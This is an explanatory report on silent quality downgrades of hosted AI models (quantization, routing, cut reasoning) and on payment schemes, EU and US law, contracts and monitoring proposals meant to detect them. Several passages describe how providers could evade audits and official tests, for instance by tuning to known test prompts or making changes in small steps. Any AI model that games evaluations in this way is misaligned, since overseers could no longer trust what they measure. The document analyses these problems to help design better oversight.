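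In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) applied this method to 21,024 posted prices for AI services, using a capability scale built from 4,605 benchmark scores. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price per token of the same models fell by about 7% a year. After adjusting for quality, Zhu estimated a fall of about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. Zhu could not establish from the data that the quality-adjusted price of a completed task fell. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* reported a roughly 600-fold fall in token prices between 2020 and 2026, so the apparent rate of progress depends heavily on the period and on what counts as the product.

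Zhu's results are also sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. Removing six reference points that some models may have seen in training barely changed the models' ranking, but it made the estimated price decline much smaller under two ways of handling measurement error. Different sets of benchmarks can therefore produce similar rankings but different estimates of how much better one model is than another, and a quality-adjusted price requires the size of that difference.

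Neither approach would catch most silent downgrades. Tracking the price of the same model assumes that the same name means the same product. The hedonic method measures quality by benchmark scores, and a score recorded before a downgrade doesn't fall when the provider later quantizes the model. To catch them, someone would have to keep retesting the service that customers actually get.

### Why one quality score isn't enough for AI

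Even with constant retesting, AI has no obvious equivalent of price per gram. Suppose a model's share of correct answers falls from 90% to 81% while its price stays the same. Each correct answer now costs 11% more, but the number of wrong answers has nearly doubled. If 100 answers cost $10 and each mistake costs a customer $5 to repair, the total bill rises by 75%, from $60 to $105. Another customer who spots mistakes at a glance and asks again may hardly notice the change.

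The effect also depends on the task. A study by He and colleagues found one hosted copy of a model that was nearly normal on knowledge questions but "catastrophically degraded" on multi-step reasoning problems. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose such a copy keeps 98% of its quality on knowledge questions and 30% on reasoning. A customer who uses it for knowledge questions 90% of the time keeps 91% of the original quality, which raises the effective price by about 10%. A customer with the opposite mix keeps 37%, which raises it by about 170%.

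An official price index could average over customers, but someone would have to choose the weights, and the average would describe few customers accurately. Safety is even harder to include. A user who never asks about weapons gets no direct benefit when a model refuses such requests, and may find the model more useful if it refuses less. The harm from weaker refusals falls mostly on other people, so the price customers will pay is a poor measure of the value of safety.

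### Test purchases

Investigators can also measure hidden quality by posing as ordinary customers. For example, they take a car with a known fault to several garages and compare each repair and bill with what the car needed. This works for credence goods because the investigators know what is wrong beforehand.

Rasch and Waibel (2015) used checks of this kind by the German Automobile Association to study why garages overcharge. Garages were less likely to overcharge if they faced strong competition or were highly competent, and more likely if they were in financial trouble or cared little about their reputation. The finding about competition is more encouraging than Klein and Leffler's theory, perhaps because customers with other garages nearby can switch more easily. The finding about financial trouble fits the reputation example, since a firm that may soon close has less future business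 to lose.

Test purchases cost much less for AI than for car repairs, but they are harder to disguise because a provider can compare all the requests from an account, while a garage sees one car that looks like any other. Open-ended answers are also hard to score.

Economists can also expose mistreatment by comparing expert customers with everyone else. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which ordinary people were a third more likely than doctors and their families to have one of seven major operations. A similar comparison for AI could show whether a provider gives known researchers better service than new accounts that send the same requests.

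### How payment shapes what AI providers do

Economists have begun to model AI services directly, and much of their work concerns payment by the token. Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues show in *Test-Time Compute Games* (2026) that charging this way gives providers a reason to use more computation even when it barely improves the answers. If a provider charges $10 per million tokens and each million costs it $4, then 1,000 useless tokens earn it a profit of 0.6 cents. The incentive disappears when the provider's chips are fully in use, because it would have sold the same capacity to another customer anyway.

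Providers can overstate the number of visible tokens as well as hidden ones. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of the answer "Tangier, Morocco", which a model might produce as four tokens. A provider could claim that the model had split the same words into more, shorter tokens, and the customer would see no difference. The paper proposes an auditor with access to the model's next-token probabilities. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) instead proposes charging by the character, since the character count doesn't depend on how the model split the text.

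Each way of charging protects customers from some kinds of cheating and exposes them to others. Charging by the character removes the incentive to misreport tokens, but doesn't stop a provider from using a cheaper model. If the provider charged only for visible characters, it would also have a new reason to cut hidden reasoning, which would cost it money and earn nothing.

| Customer pays for | Shortening the reasoning | Padding the reasoning | Quantizing or swapping the model |
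|---|---|---|---|
| A monthly subscription | Profitable | Unprofitable | Profitable |
| Every token, including hidden ones | Usually unprofitable | Profitable if chips are free | Profitable |
| Every visible character | Profitable | Unprofitable | Profitable |
| Successful results only | Profitable if success rarely suffers | Unprofitable | Profitable if success rarely suffers |

Paying only for successful results can give a provider reason to use the better model, but the customer may have to pay much more than the service costs to provide. Suppose an expensive model costs the provider 5 cents per task and succeeds 80% of the time, while a cheap one costs 1 cent and succeeds 60% of the time. The provider earns more with the expensive model only if the customer pays more than 20 cents per success, because the extra 20 percentage points of success must cover 4 cents of extra cost. At 20 cents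 per success, the customer pays an average of 16 cents per task for a service that costs 5 cents to provide.

Paying per success becomes very expensive when the downgrade is small. If a quantized copy costs 4 cents and succeeds 79% of the time, the customer would have to pay $1 per success to make running the original worthwhile for the provider. But a customer who values a success at less than $1 would be better off with the quantized copy if the provider passed on the 1-cent saving. The harm to that customer comes from the secrecy and from paying the old price.

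Researchers have tried to make such contracts cheaper and more reliable. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) summarises work by Saig and colleagues (2024), who designed payments that still work when the customer is unsure of the provider's costs. Their contracts are closely related to statistical tests of whether the results look like the work of the promised model. Evaluating answers can also be expensive and unreliable, and unreliable evaluation can discourage honest providers, who might pay for a good model and still get a bad score. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* addresses these problems by letting the customer decide, as evidence comes in, whether to pay for more evaluation.

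*Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) studies a provider that secretly chooses which model to run and how many tokens it may use. The paper derives the best payment rule among those that pay a fixed amount plus a share of measured performance. In simulations based on mathematics and general knowledge benchmarks, customers and providers learned to behave roughly as the theory predicts. However, the main theoretical model assumes that checking answers costs nothing, and the benchmarks have known right answers.

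Auctions could make providers compete on quality as well as price. In the design by Artola Velasco and colleagues, each provider bids a price and an expected quality, and the winner's payment depends on how much more value it offers than the runner-up. *Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference* (2026) describes a platform where providers compete to supply a guaranteed level of quality. Customers may pay less than they do now if several qualified providers have similar costs, but more if one provider is much cheaper to run than its rivals. Such a guarantee also requires someone to measure quality on the customer's own tasks and to keep measuring it after the auction.

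## What does the law now require providers to disclose?

The AI safety laws of the EU, California and New York don't require a provider to tell users every time it quantizes a model, reroutes requests or cuts reasoning. They can require a new safety report after a large enough change, but they mostly leave the provider to judge what is large enough. EU consumer law comes closer to banning silent downgrades because it requires companies to tell consumers about changes to a digital service, but it doesn't protect most businesses that buy a model through an API.

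| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What triggers a new report or notice | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | In force | A change that materially undermines the developer's safety case | The EU's AI Office, and sometimes the public in summary |
| California's SB 53 | In force | A new or "substantially modified" frontier model | The public |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | A new or "substantially modified" frontier model | The public |
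| EU Digital Content Directive | In force through national laws | A change to a continuing service beyond what the contract requires | The consumer |

### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them. Developers of the most powerful models must also evaluate and reduce "systemic risks", such as large cyberattacks or help with biological weapons. The Act presumes that a model poses such risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. These duties began in August 2025. The European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, but models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

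The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) contains the details about changes after release. Developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the Act, and those that don't sign have to show compliance in some other way. In a statement published with the code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the independent experts who led the drafting explain that they assumed the chapter would cover only about 5 to 15 companies.

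Before releasing a model, a signatory gives the AI Office a report on why the model's systemic risks are acceptable. It must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that this justification has been "materially undermined". One example in the Code is a material change in the model's capabilities, its propensities (tendencies such as deceiving people) or its affordances (such as the tools and computing power it can use). If the signatory makes the change deliberately, it must complete a full new risk assessment before releasing the changed model.

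Quantization would probably meet this test if it made a model much more willing to help with weapons. The answer is less clear if it only made the model less accurate. The Code lists "lack of performance reliability" and discriminatory bias among the propensities that can create systemic risk, so a developer can't ignore them. But the report is meant to justify systemic risks, and a few more wrong answers would seldom affect those risks.

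For reasoning, the Code gives an "increase in inference compute" as an example of a change that could require an update, although it doesn't mention a decrease. This makes sense if the main worry is that a model will become more capable, but in experiments by Fu and colleagues, models were far more likely to carry out disguised harmful requests when they reasoned less. The example isn't exhaustive, and the Code's introduction states that the computing resources available to a model can affect how well its safeguards work. A large cut in reasoning could therefore also require an update, but the Code doesn't specify how large.

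The safety chapter applies to models and not to the systems built around them, but a change to a router may still call for an update, because possible reasons for an update include a material change in how a model is used or integrated into a system. A developer that began sending many risky requests to a weaker model might have to reassess the risk, particularly if its report had assumed that the stronger model would answer them.

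A developer also can't exclude a quantized copy from its risk assessment by calling it a different version, because the Code generally treats widely used versions as part of the same model. However, the Code only requires developers to give outside evaluators the most capable version on the market and the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. This makes sense for finding dangerous abilities, but evaluators may never get the cheaper version that most people use.

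Smaller changes may reach the AI Office later. Signatories have to update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as for models whose capabilities, propensities and affordances haven't changed. The updated report describes the versions on the market and includes the system prompt and a changelog. Users may never see any of this, because signatories have to publish a summary only if it is necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, and they can remove sensitive commercial information.

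The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* requires signatories to keep a model's documentation up to date and to give information to companies that build on the model and, on request, to the AI Office. The standard form covers the model's properties and its energy use when answering requests, according to Freshfields' *The final general purpose AI code of practice*. Quantization could make some of those entries out of date, but the chapter gives ordinary chatbot users no right to see the form.

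### When does a changed model count as a new one?

In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on who counts as the provider of a modified model. According to the law firm Orrick's summary, *EU Commission* (2025), a model changed by its original developer remains part of "the same model's lifecycle, never a new model". The developer's existing duties continue, but the change doesn't create a new set.

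Another company that modifies the model can become the provider of a new one. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that the basic test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines suggest that it does if it took more than a third of the computation used for the original training.

Quantization uses far less computation than this threshold. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, so the threshold would be a third of that, or 2.1 × 10²⁴. A host that quantizes the model might run 260,000 tokens of sample text through it. At two operations per parameter per token, that takes about 3.6 × 10¹⁶ operations, less than one fifty-millionth of the threshold. Even if the rest of the procedure took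 a thousand times as much computation, the total would still be far below the threshold.

Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) describes the compute threshold as only one indication of a significant change, so quantization might still count if it badly damaged a model's refusals. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* says that companies become providers "only in exceptional circumstances, specifically when" they exceed the one-third threshold. A host that followed the FAQ would conclude that it could quantize an open model without taking on a developer's duties.

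### California and New York

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk.

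SB 53 doesn't define "substantially modified". Instead, each large developer must publish a safety framework that describes how it decides when a modification is substantial enough to report. One developer could report any change that noticeably weakens refusals, while another could report only retrained models. A developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, so promising to report more carries more legal risk.

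Quantization would therefore require a new report only if it met the developer's own definition of a substantial modification. The law would be less likely to cover a change to a router, because the provider may not have modified either of the models that the router sends requests to. If the smaller model was trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, it might not count as a frontier model. A developer that lowered reasoning effort could argue that it hadn't modified the model, because the weights are unchanged, though its framework could treat the change as substantial.

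Even a new report might not reveal the downgrade, because SB 53 requires details such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, but not numerical precision, routing rules or reasoning effort. Ferrara warns that evaluations under SB 53 and the EU AI Act may describe a full-precision model while users get a compressed one. A stated precision can also mislead, since the usual labels misstated the amount of compression by a factor of 3 to 14 in the cases Ferrara examined.

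SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. This could matter if a developer claimed that all its users got the tested version when it knew that half didn't. But a catastrophic risk has to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, so the ban usually wouldn't cover a false claim about how well a model writes code. Only California's Attorney General can seek the fines, which are at most $1 million per violation, or less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to be fined.

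New York's RAISE Act has nearly the same rule on modified models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* requires large developers to explain "in detail" how they decide that a model is substantially modified. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Users can't sue under the act. The act gives a new state office a role in making rules, which New York might use to define "substantially modified" more precisely.

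Large developers also have to file a statement with that office and renew it every two years, or sooner if the information materially changes. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, so a silent downgrade wouldn't require a new one.

Neither SB 53 nor the New York State Senate bill covers a company that only hosts other developers' models, because both define a frontier developer as someone who has trained a frontier model or started to. The published experiments on quantization apply most directly to these hosting companies.

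The federal government may also challenge both laws. An executive order of 11 December 2025 directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order doesn't itself repeal either law.

### What counts as a substantial change?

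Abraham and Bucknall argue that rules based on "material" or "substantial" changes lack behavioural thresholds. For example, none of these laws specifies how many points a model's refusal rate can fall before the developer has to test it again. The EU guidelines do set a numerical threshold, but it measures the computation used to make a change and is mainly useful for fine-tuning. A host could fine-tune a model heavily with little effect on its safety, while rounding its weights could take a few minutes and badly weaken its refusals.

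Flexible wording is defensible because models change constantly, and a fixed threshold could require new reports for harmless changes or encourage developers to keep changes just below it. Flexibility also lets a regulator consider a danger that no benchmark measures. But it works only if someone checks the developer's judgement, and outsiders often don't know that a model has changed. The AI Office is better placed than users to check, because the Commission can now demand documents and run its own evaluations.

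### Consumer law

The EU's Digital Content Directive of 2019 covers digital services that consumers pay for, and many that they get in exchange for personal data. National laws have applied its rules since 2022. A company that supplies a service over time must meet three conditions to make changes beyond those needed to keep the service in line with the contract. The contract must allow the change for a valid reason, the change must not cost the consumer extra, and the company must clearly tell the consumer about it.

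If the change harms the consumer's use of the service more than slightly, the company also has to give reasonable advance notice. The consumer can then cancel without charge within 30 days, unless the company lets them keep the unchanged version at no extra cost. Anthropic came fairly close to this approach when it lowered the default effort in Claude Code, because it displayed a notice and users could switch back.

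These rules don't depend on how the company made the change, so they could apply to quantization, routing and reasoning effort. A provider might still argue that an optimisation most users can't notice doesn't change the service. That argument is plausible for a faster kernel that gives equally good answers, but it would be much weaker for a router that sends difficult questions to a worse model.

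The directive also requires a service to have the quality that consumers can reasonably expect, taking into account the company's public statements. Anthropic's statement that it never reduces quality because of demand could therefore matter in a dispute. If the service falls short, consumers can ask the company to fix it, and may be entitled to a lower price or, if the problem isn't minor, to cancel. If a defect appears in a continuing service, the company must prove that the service met the contract at that time. This helps subscribers, who can't inspect the model, although they would still need some evidence of a problem.

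EU law bans businesses from misleading consumers about a product's main characteristics or hiding information consumers need to make a decision. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive practices, including misleading omissions, if they would matter to a reasonable customer. Customers can't sue under the FTC Act, but many state consumer laws let them sue.

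The best-known cases about unannounced downgrades involve phones and mobile data. In 2020 Apple agreed to pay €25 million in France for failing to tell iPhone owners that software updates could slow their phones. Apple had said it slowed phones with old batteries to prevent unexpected shutdowns. The French case was about Apple's failure to inform owners, so a good technical reason for a downgrade may not excuse a company that hides it.

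AT&T paid $60 million in 2019 to settle an FTC case over "unlimited" data plans. The FTC alleged that AT&T had sharply slowed customers' connections once they used a certain amount of data, without adequately telling them. This resembles a flat-rate AI subscription that gives heavy users a cheaper model. But a slow connection is much easier to measure than a slightly worse answer, and AT&T's promise of "unlimited" data was unusually clear.

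The FTC has also acted on claims about AI quality. In 2025 it accused Workado of advertising an AI-text detector as 98% accurate when independent testing had put it at 53% on general content. A model's name alone is not such a precise claim, so an FTC case over a silent downgrade would be easier if the provider had promised a particular snapshot, numerical precision or benchmark score.

### What contracts promise

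Businesses that buy through an API mostly depend on their contracts. The Digital Content Directive protects individuals acting outside their trade or profession, though EU countries can extend its rules to others. Standard contracts for AI services usually promise much less about the quality of answers than about uptime.

A typical service-level agreement covers uptime and sometimes speed. If a provider promises 99.9% uptime, its service can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month before it owes the customer a credit. A provider that served a 4-bit model all month without an outage would keep this promise, and might find a promise about speed easier to keep.

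OpenAI's consumer terms of December 2024 offered the service "as is" and didn't guarantee accurate answers. They generally limited OpenAI's liability to the greater of $100 or what the customer had paid for the service in the previous 12 months. For someone paying $20 a month, that limit was at most $240. In the EU, such terms can't override consumers' rights under the Digital Content Directive.

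Technical documentation can contain more specific promises, such as Anthropic's promise not to change the weights or configuration behind an existing identifier. A customer could argue that this promise forms part of the contract, or that breaking it would be misleading. Either argument would be harder to make for an alias, since providers openly reserve the right to point an alias at another snapshot.

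Contracts can also make downgrades harder to prove. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of nine developers had terms that restricted benchmarking or could be read as restricting it. Cohere, which had one of the highest transparency scores in their audit, banned use of its service for "any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". The other five more broadly banned customers from using their services to compete with them. Together AI, which stood out among hosts for publishing its models' precision, also banned benchmarking.

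Developers have enforced such clauses. In 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's API access under a ban on competing uses, and press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. The two companies are direct rivals, so the case doesn't show that Anthropic would cut off an academic auditor, but an auditor can't rule it out.

### Half the traffic moves to a 4-bit model

Suppose a large developer that has signed the EU Code sells a chatbot and an API in Europe and the United States. In December 2026, it moves half its traffic to a 4-bit copy of its best model without changing the model's name. In its own tests, the original helps with 1% of dangerous requests and the copy with 3%. If dangerous requests are split evenly between the two, the overall rate rises from 1% to 2%.

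Under the Code, the developer has to ask whether this undermines its case that the risks are acceptable. If the case relied heavily on refusals, this probably does undermine it, and the developer should have completed a new assessment before the switch. If strong filters catch nearly all the harmful answers, the developer could reasonably decide that the case still holds. The AI Office might then not learn of the 4-bit copy until the next six-monthly report. Either way, the Code would not require the developer to tell users.

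In California, the developer had to publish a new transparency report by the time of the switch if its framework counts a doubling of harmful answers as a substantial modification, but not if the framework counts only retraining. New York's act would not yet apply in December. After 1 January it would apply much the same test, although a change made before that date might not trigger a report.

The developer would probably have broken EU consumer law by not telling its subscribers, if a court treated the switch as a change to the service. Whether they could cancel without charge would depend on how much worse the chatbot had become. A one-point drop in average accuracy might be minor, but frequent failures at a task the developer advertises would not be. In the United States, the FTC would have a stronger case if the developer had advertised the original model's test results or promised that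 the model wouldn't change.

API customers who had paid for a fixed snapshot might have a claim for breach of contract, but the liability limit could make it worth little. Customers using an alias would have a weaker claim, and the uptime guarantee wouldn't help either group.

A company hosting someone else's open model would have fewer duties. California's and New York's laws wouldn't cover it, and quantization alone would almost certainly not make the company a provider of a new model under the EU guidelines. If it sold only to businesses and had never stated the model's precision, it might not have to tell anyone about the same switch.

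## Which monitoring and disclosure rules would work?

The most promising rules would require providers to log every change to the serving stack and forbid them from banning outside tests. Customers could use the log to learn about changes the provider knows it has made. Outside tests can also catch bugs, and they give providers a reason to log changes honestly. Experience with cars suggests that it helps to test products under real conditions of use. The evidence is more mixed on whether companies improve when they have to publish information about quality.

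### Public change logs

A rule requiring change logs would add little work, since eight of the nine developers that Abraham and Bucknall studied already publish them. But these logs mostly cover new models and prices. Only three or four of the nine developers (the paper gives both figures) describe changes in how existing models behave, and only two flag changes that affect safety. Only Mistral includes chatbot updates in its log for developers.

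A fuller log would have helped users of Claude Code in April 2026. Anyone who noticed worse answers on 17 April could have seen that Anthropic had added a length limit to the system prompt the day before. Instead, users had to wait a week for the postmortem. Providers can't log bugs they don't know about, such as Anthropic's routing error of 2025. But a log entry for Anthropic's load balancing change could still have been a clue, because complaints jumped the same day.

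A provider could get around the rule by writing "performance improvements" beside every entry, or by listing a switch to 4-bit weights among fifty harmless changes. This would be harder if the provider had to state in each entry which component changed, which products are affected and whether the change makes the model cheaper to run.

### Naming the tested configuration

Ferrara wants safety evaluations to state the precision and configuration of the system tested, and calls this "a small, cheap, and specific ask". If the host also published its configuration, a customer could then see that a developer had tested a 16-bit model while the host was selling a 4-bit copy. Together AI already lists a format for each model, such as MXFP4, FP8 or INT8. Abraham and Bucknall conclude that the other hosts could do the same but choose not to.

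Disclosing only a model's numerical format, such as 4-bit, isn't enough, because two 4-bit copies of the same model can differ in how often they refuse requests. Disclosing a hash of the model's files and the settings used to run them would be much more precise and take almost no effort. But a provider could still test an expensive configuration, disclose it accurately and serve a cheaper one.

Ferrara therefore also wants developers to test the compressed versions, using open-ended questions in several languages. He would be wary of a rule requiring a particular fix, because asking a compressed model to reason before answering roughly halved the stereotyping he measured in some model families but made no difference in others.

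### What restaurant grades achieved

Change logs and labels help only if someone acts on them. The best-known evidence that people do comes from Los Angeles County, which in January 1998 began issuing hygiene grades for restaurants to display in their windows. Jin and Leslie's *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* found that the grades raised inspection scores by about 5%. Restaurants with an A earned about 5% more than those with a B; before the grades, hygiene scores had made no difference to revenue. Hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by 20%. Nearly thirty other jurisdictions later adopted restaurant grading, and its supporters often cited the drop in admissions.

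The result on illness has not held up. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2018) used more than five times as much hospital data and found that a large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before grading began. Illness then fell sharply across the region, and Jin and Leslie's method showed almost the same apparent effect in counties that had not introduced grades.

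Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the results on scores and revenue. But Jin and Leslie had used the fall in illness as evidence that kitchens were cleaner and that inspectors hadn't just become more lenient. Without that evidence, the rise in scores is harder to interpret. A later, more favourable study compared salmonella infections in New York City with those in the rest of the state before and after grading. Food Safety News' *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce Salmonella illnesses in New York City* (2018) reported that the grades had helped.

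Disclosure can also backfire. Ho and colleagues cite a study concluding that report cards on heart surgery had done more harm than good because of how hospitals selected patients. An AI provider judged on how often it refuses harmful requests could similarly improve its score by refusing more harmless ones.

AI services are harder to grade than restaurants. A county inspector can walk into a kitchen, and a diner who sees a B can choose another restaurant. Nobody inspects AI providers' servers in this way, and a single grade would hide large differences in performance between tasks. Inspections also cost money. New York City budgeted $3.2 million to introduce its grades, which increased its spending on food safety by about 19%.

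### Fixed snapshots

A rule requiring providers to offer fixed snapshots would protect API customers when a provider switches an alias to a worse model. Five of the nine developers in Abraham and Bucknall's audit document a way to do this. But a snapshot usually fixes only the weights, so the provider can still store the KV cache at lower precision or loosen a filter. The rule would cover more downgrades if the provider also had to fix, or at least version, the precision, system prompt and default reasoning effort.

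Snapshots are expensive because the provider has to keep old models running for a few customers. If a model needs eight chips that cost $3 an hour each, keeping it available for a year costs about $210,000, even if hardly anyone uses it. A provider could technically comply by retiring each snapshot after a few weeks, so the rule would need to set a minimum lifetime, with an exception for snapshots that have serious security flaws.

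Chatbot users rarely get to choose a model snapshot. A provider could at least show them which one they are using, but none of the seven developers with a chatbot did.

### Three triggers for disclosure and testing

Abraham and Bucknall want to replace vague terms such as "material change" with three triggers.

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Benchmark scores or refusals shift beyond a threshold, or the model gains a dangerous ability | Repeat the full safety evaluation |
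| Drift | Answers to a large set of prompts change by more than a set amount | Update the model's documentation |
| Component | The provider changes the system prompt, a classifier, the retrieval system, the router, tool access, the reasoning budget or the tokenizer | Log a notice within a fixed period |

The component trigger would be the easiest to enforce, because it depends on what the provider did rather than on a disputed measurement. It would have covered the lower default effort and the length limit in Claude Code. But the list omits quantization, which Abraham and Bucknall class as a change to the model itself. A provider might therefore have to give notice of a quantized copy only if its behaviour changed enough to set off another trigger. Adding numerical precision to the list would fix this.

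The capability trigger requires large tests, since measuring a shift of a point or two takes thousands of prompts. A provider could also avoid it by making changes in small steps. If the threshold were 2 points, five changes that each lowered a score by 1.5 points would lower it by 7.5 in total without setting off the trigger. To prevent this, the rule should require the provider to compare each new version with the last one that had a full evaluation.

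The drift trigger can catch changes that cancel out in an average, like those in Mistral-7B's refusals after researchers rounded its cache. But nearly harmless changes also cause drift. A 5% threshold would have flagged two of the three 8-bit copies in Kaya's forced-start test, even though their overall rates barely moved.

Providers could also tune their systems to do well on the official test prompts. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the prompts regularly or letting qualified outsiders use secret ones, but admit this wouldn't eliminate the problem.

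### Pre-approved changes in medical software

The United States already has a system for deciding in advance which changes to a medical device need a new review. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally requires a new application when a company changes a device that is already on sale, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. That rule is awkward for AI software, which companies expect to update, so a company can ask the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the company will test them, and their likely effects, according to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). If the FDA approves the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application.

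*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung disease, was updated under one of these plans. The new version had to meet the accuracy targets set for the original, and its developers checked that it did no worse than the old version in subgroups of patients. A plan for a language model might similarly allow 8-bit rounding if refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests both stayed within one percentage point of the original model's.

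Few AI medical devices have a predetermined change control plan. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) examined 794 AI devices authorised between 2023 and 2025. Only 43 (5.4%) had a plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans for 28 of 168 devices authorised in 2024.

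Users may not hear about changes even when there is a plan. Dabek and colleagues found no reported arrangements for notifying users in about a quarter of the plans they examined. Of the plans with reported arrangements, 70% used changes to labels or instructions, and only 30% involved contacting users directly.

A medical company gains from a plan because it avoids a new application, but AI developers lack this incentive because they generally don't need approval to release or change a model. The EU could create a similar incentive by letting developers skip a full risk assessment for changes that the AI Office had approved in advance. Even then, a chatbot would be harder to assess than Fibresolve, which performs one task and can be checked against known diagnoses.

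### Independent monitoring

These rules all depend largely on what providers report about themselves. Independent monitors could test the service directly, using cheap hourly checks and a larger set of questions when a check raised an alarm. Such testing might deter downgrades even if it missed most of them. In the earlier reputation example, a secret downgrade became unprofitable once the monthly chance of discovery exceeded about 5%, even if only a tenth of customers would leave, so a monitor with a 10% chance of exposing it each month would be enough.

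The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has run a similar programme for home internet since 2011. Thousands of volunteers connect a small measuring device at home, and the FCC publishes the data and methods. In the first round, DSL connections delivered 82% of their advertised speed at busy times and cable delivered 93%, according to Speed Matters' *FCC Takes America's Broadband Pulse*. By autumn 2022, eight of the twelve combinations of company and technology met or beat their advertised speeds and the other four delivered 86% to 90%, according to the FCC's *Thirteenth Measuring Broadband America Fixed Broadband Report*. We can't tell how much of the improvement the programme caused, because networks also got much faster over those years.

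The FCC also measures how consistent each service is by calculating the speed that at least 80% of customers get at least 80% of the time during busy hours. On this measure, only six of the twelve services matched their advertised speed. A similar measure for AI could reveal that some users regularly get a worse model, but the cut-offs would have to be stricter. Anthropic's routing error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in its worst hour, so a measure that ignored the worst fifth could have missed it.

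Broadband is easier to monitor than AI models because broadband companies advertise a speed that anyone can measure, while AI providers rarely promise a particular level of quality. Companies may also drop out of a monitoring programme. Telecompetitor reported that AT&T was absent from one round of the FCC's programme after taking part in earlier ones. An AI monitor could avoid relying on providers by recruiting subscribers to run tests from their own accounts. These tests would be harder for providers to spot and would cover chatbots as well as APIs.

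### Emissions tests on real roads

Carmakers have cheated on tests in much the way an AI provider might. In 2015 US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that detected official tests and reduced pollution only during them. The EU was already preparing a road test, and from September 2017 new models had to pass it as well as a laboratory test.

Cars approved under the new rules were far cleaner on the road. The Joint Research Centre's *Real Driving Emissions testing* (2023), a report by the European Commission's own scientists, covers 117 cars. Older diesels emitted up to several grams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre, against laboratory limits of 0.18 or 0.08 grams. All of the roughly 90 cars approved under the new rules met the road limit. That limit was at first a generous 2.1 times the laboratory limit, but the EU later cut it to 1.43 times and then 1.1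 times.

Roadside measurements in the UK show a similar improvement. *The impact on passenger car emissions associated with the promotion and demise* (Wilson, Farren and colleagues, 2023) estimated that diesels registered in 2015 emitted an average of 0.635 grams per kilometre, and those registered in 2022 emitted 0.182. This is a 71% fall, although the newer cars still emitted more than twice the laboratory limit. The road test probably doesn't explain the whole fall, because the scandal also put pressure on carmakers. But limits that applied only in the laboratory had done much less. According to TU Dresden's *3 Lessons from the diesel emission scandal* (2025), newer diesels for a long time polluted more on the road even as the official limits got tighter.

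A road test can still leave loopholes. The campaign group T&E found that a 2018 diesel Honda Civic met the limit in the official road test but emitted nine times as much when driven in ways the test didn't cover. In *Experimental assessment addressing EU Real-Driving Emission (RDE)*, Suarez Bertoa, Astorga-Llorens and colleagues (2019) found that emissions also rose in extreme cold and at high altitude, although the two newest cars they tested in those conditions still met the nitrogen oxide limit.

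AI providers can evade tests more easily than carmakers can. Anyone can buy a car and test it on any road, and the manufacturer can't replace its engine afterward. An AI provider sees every test question and can change the model an hour later. European regulators can also refuse to approve a car for sale, but AI models generally don't need approval.

### Contracts that discourage testing

Outside monitors who benchmark a model to check what its provider publishes may break the provider's terms and risk losing access. The six developers whose terms restrict or may discourage benchmarking include the four that scored highest for transparency in Abraham and Bucknall's audit: OpenAI, Cohere, Anthropic and Google.

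Developers have a legitimate reason to stop rivals from using their models' answers to build competing products. A contract could ban this and still explicitly allow people to test the service and publish the results.

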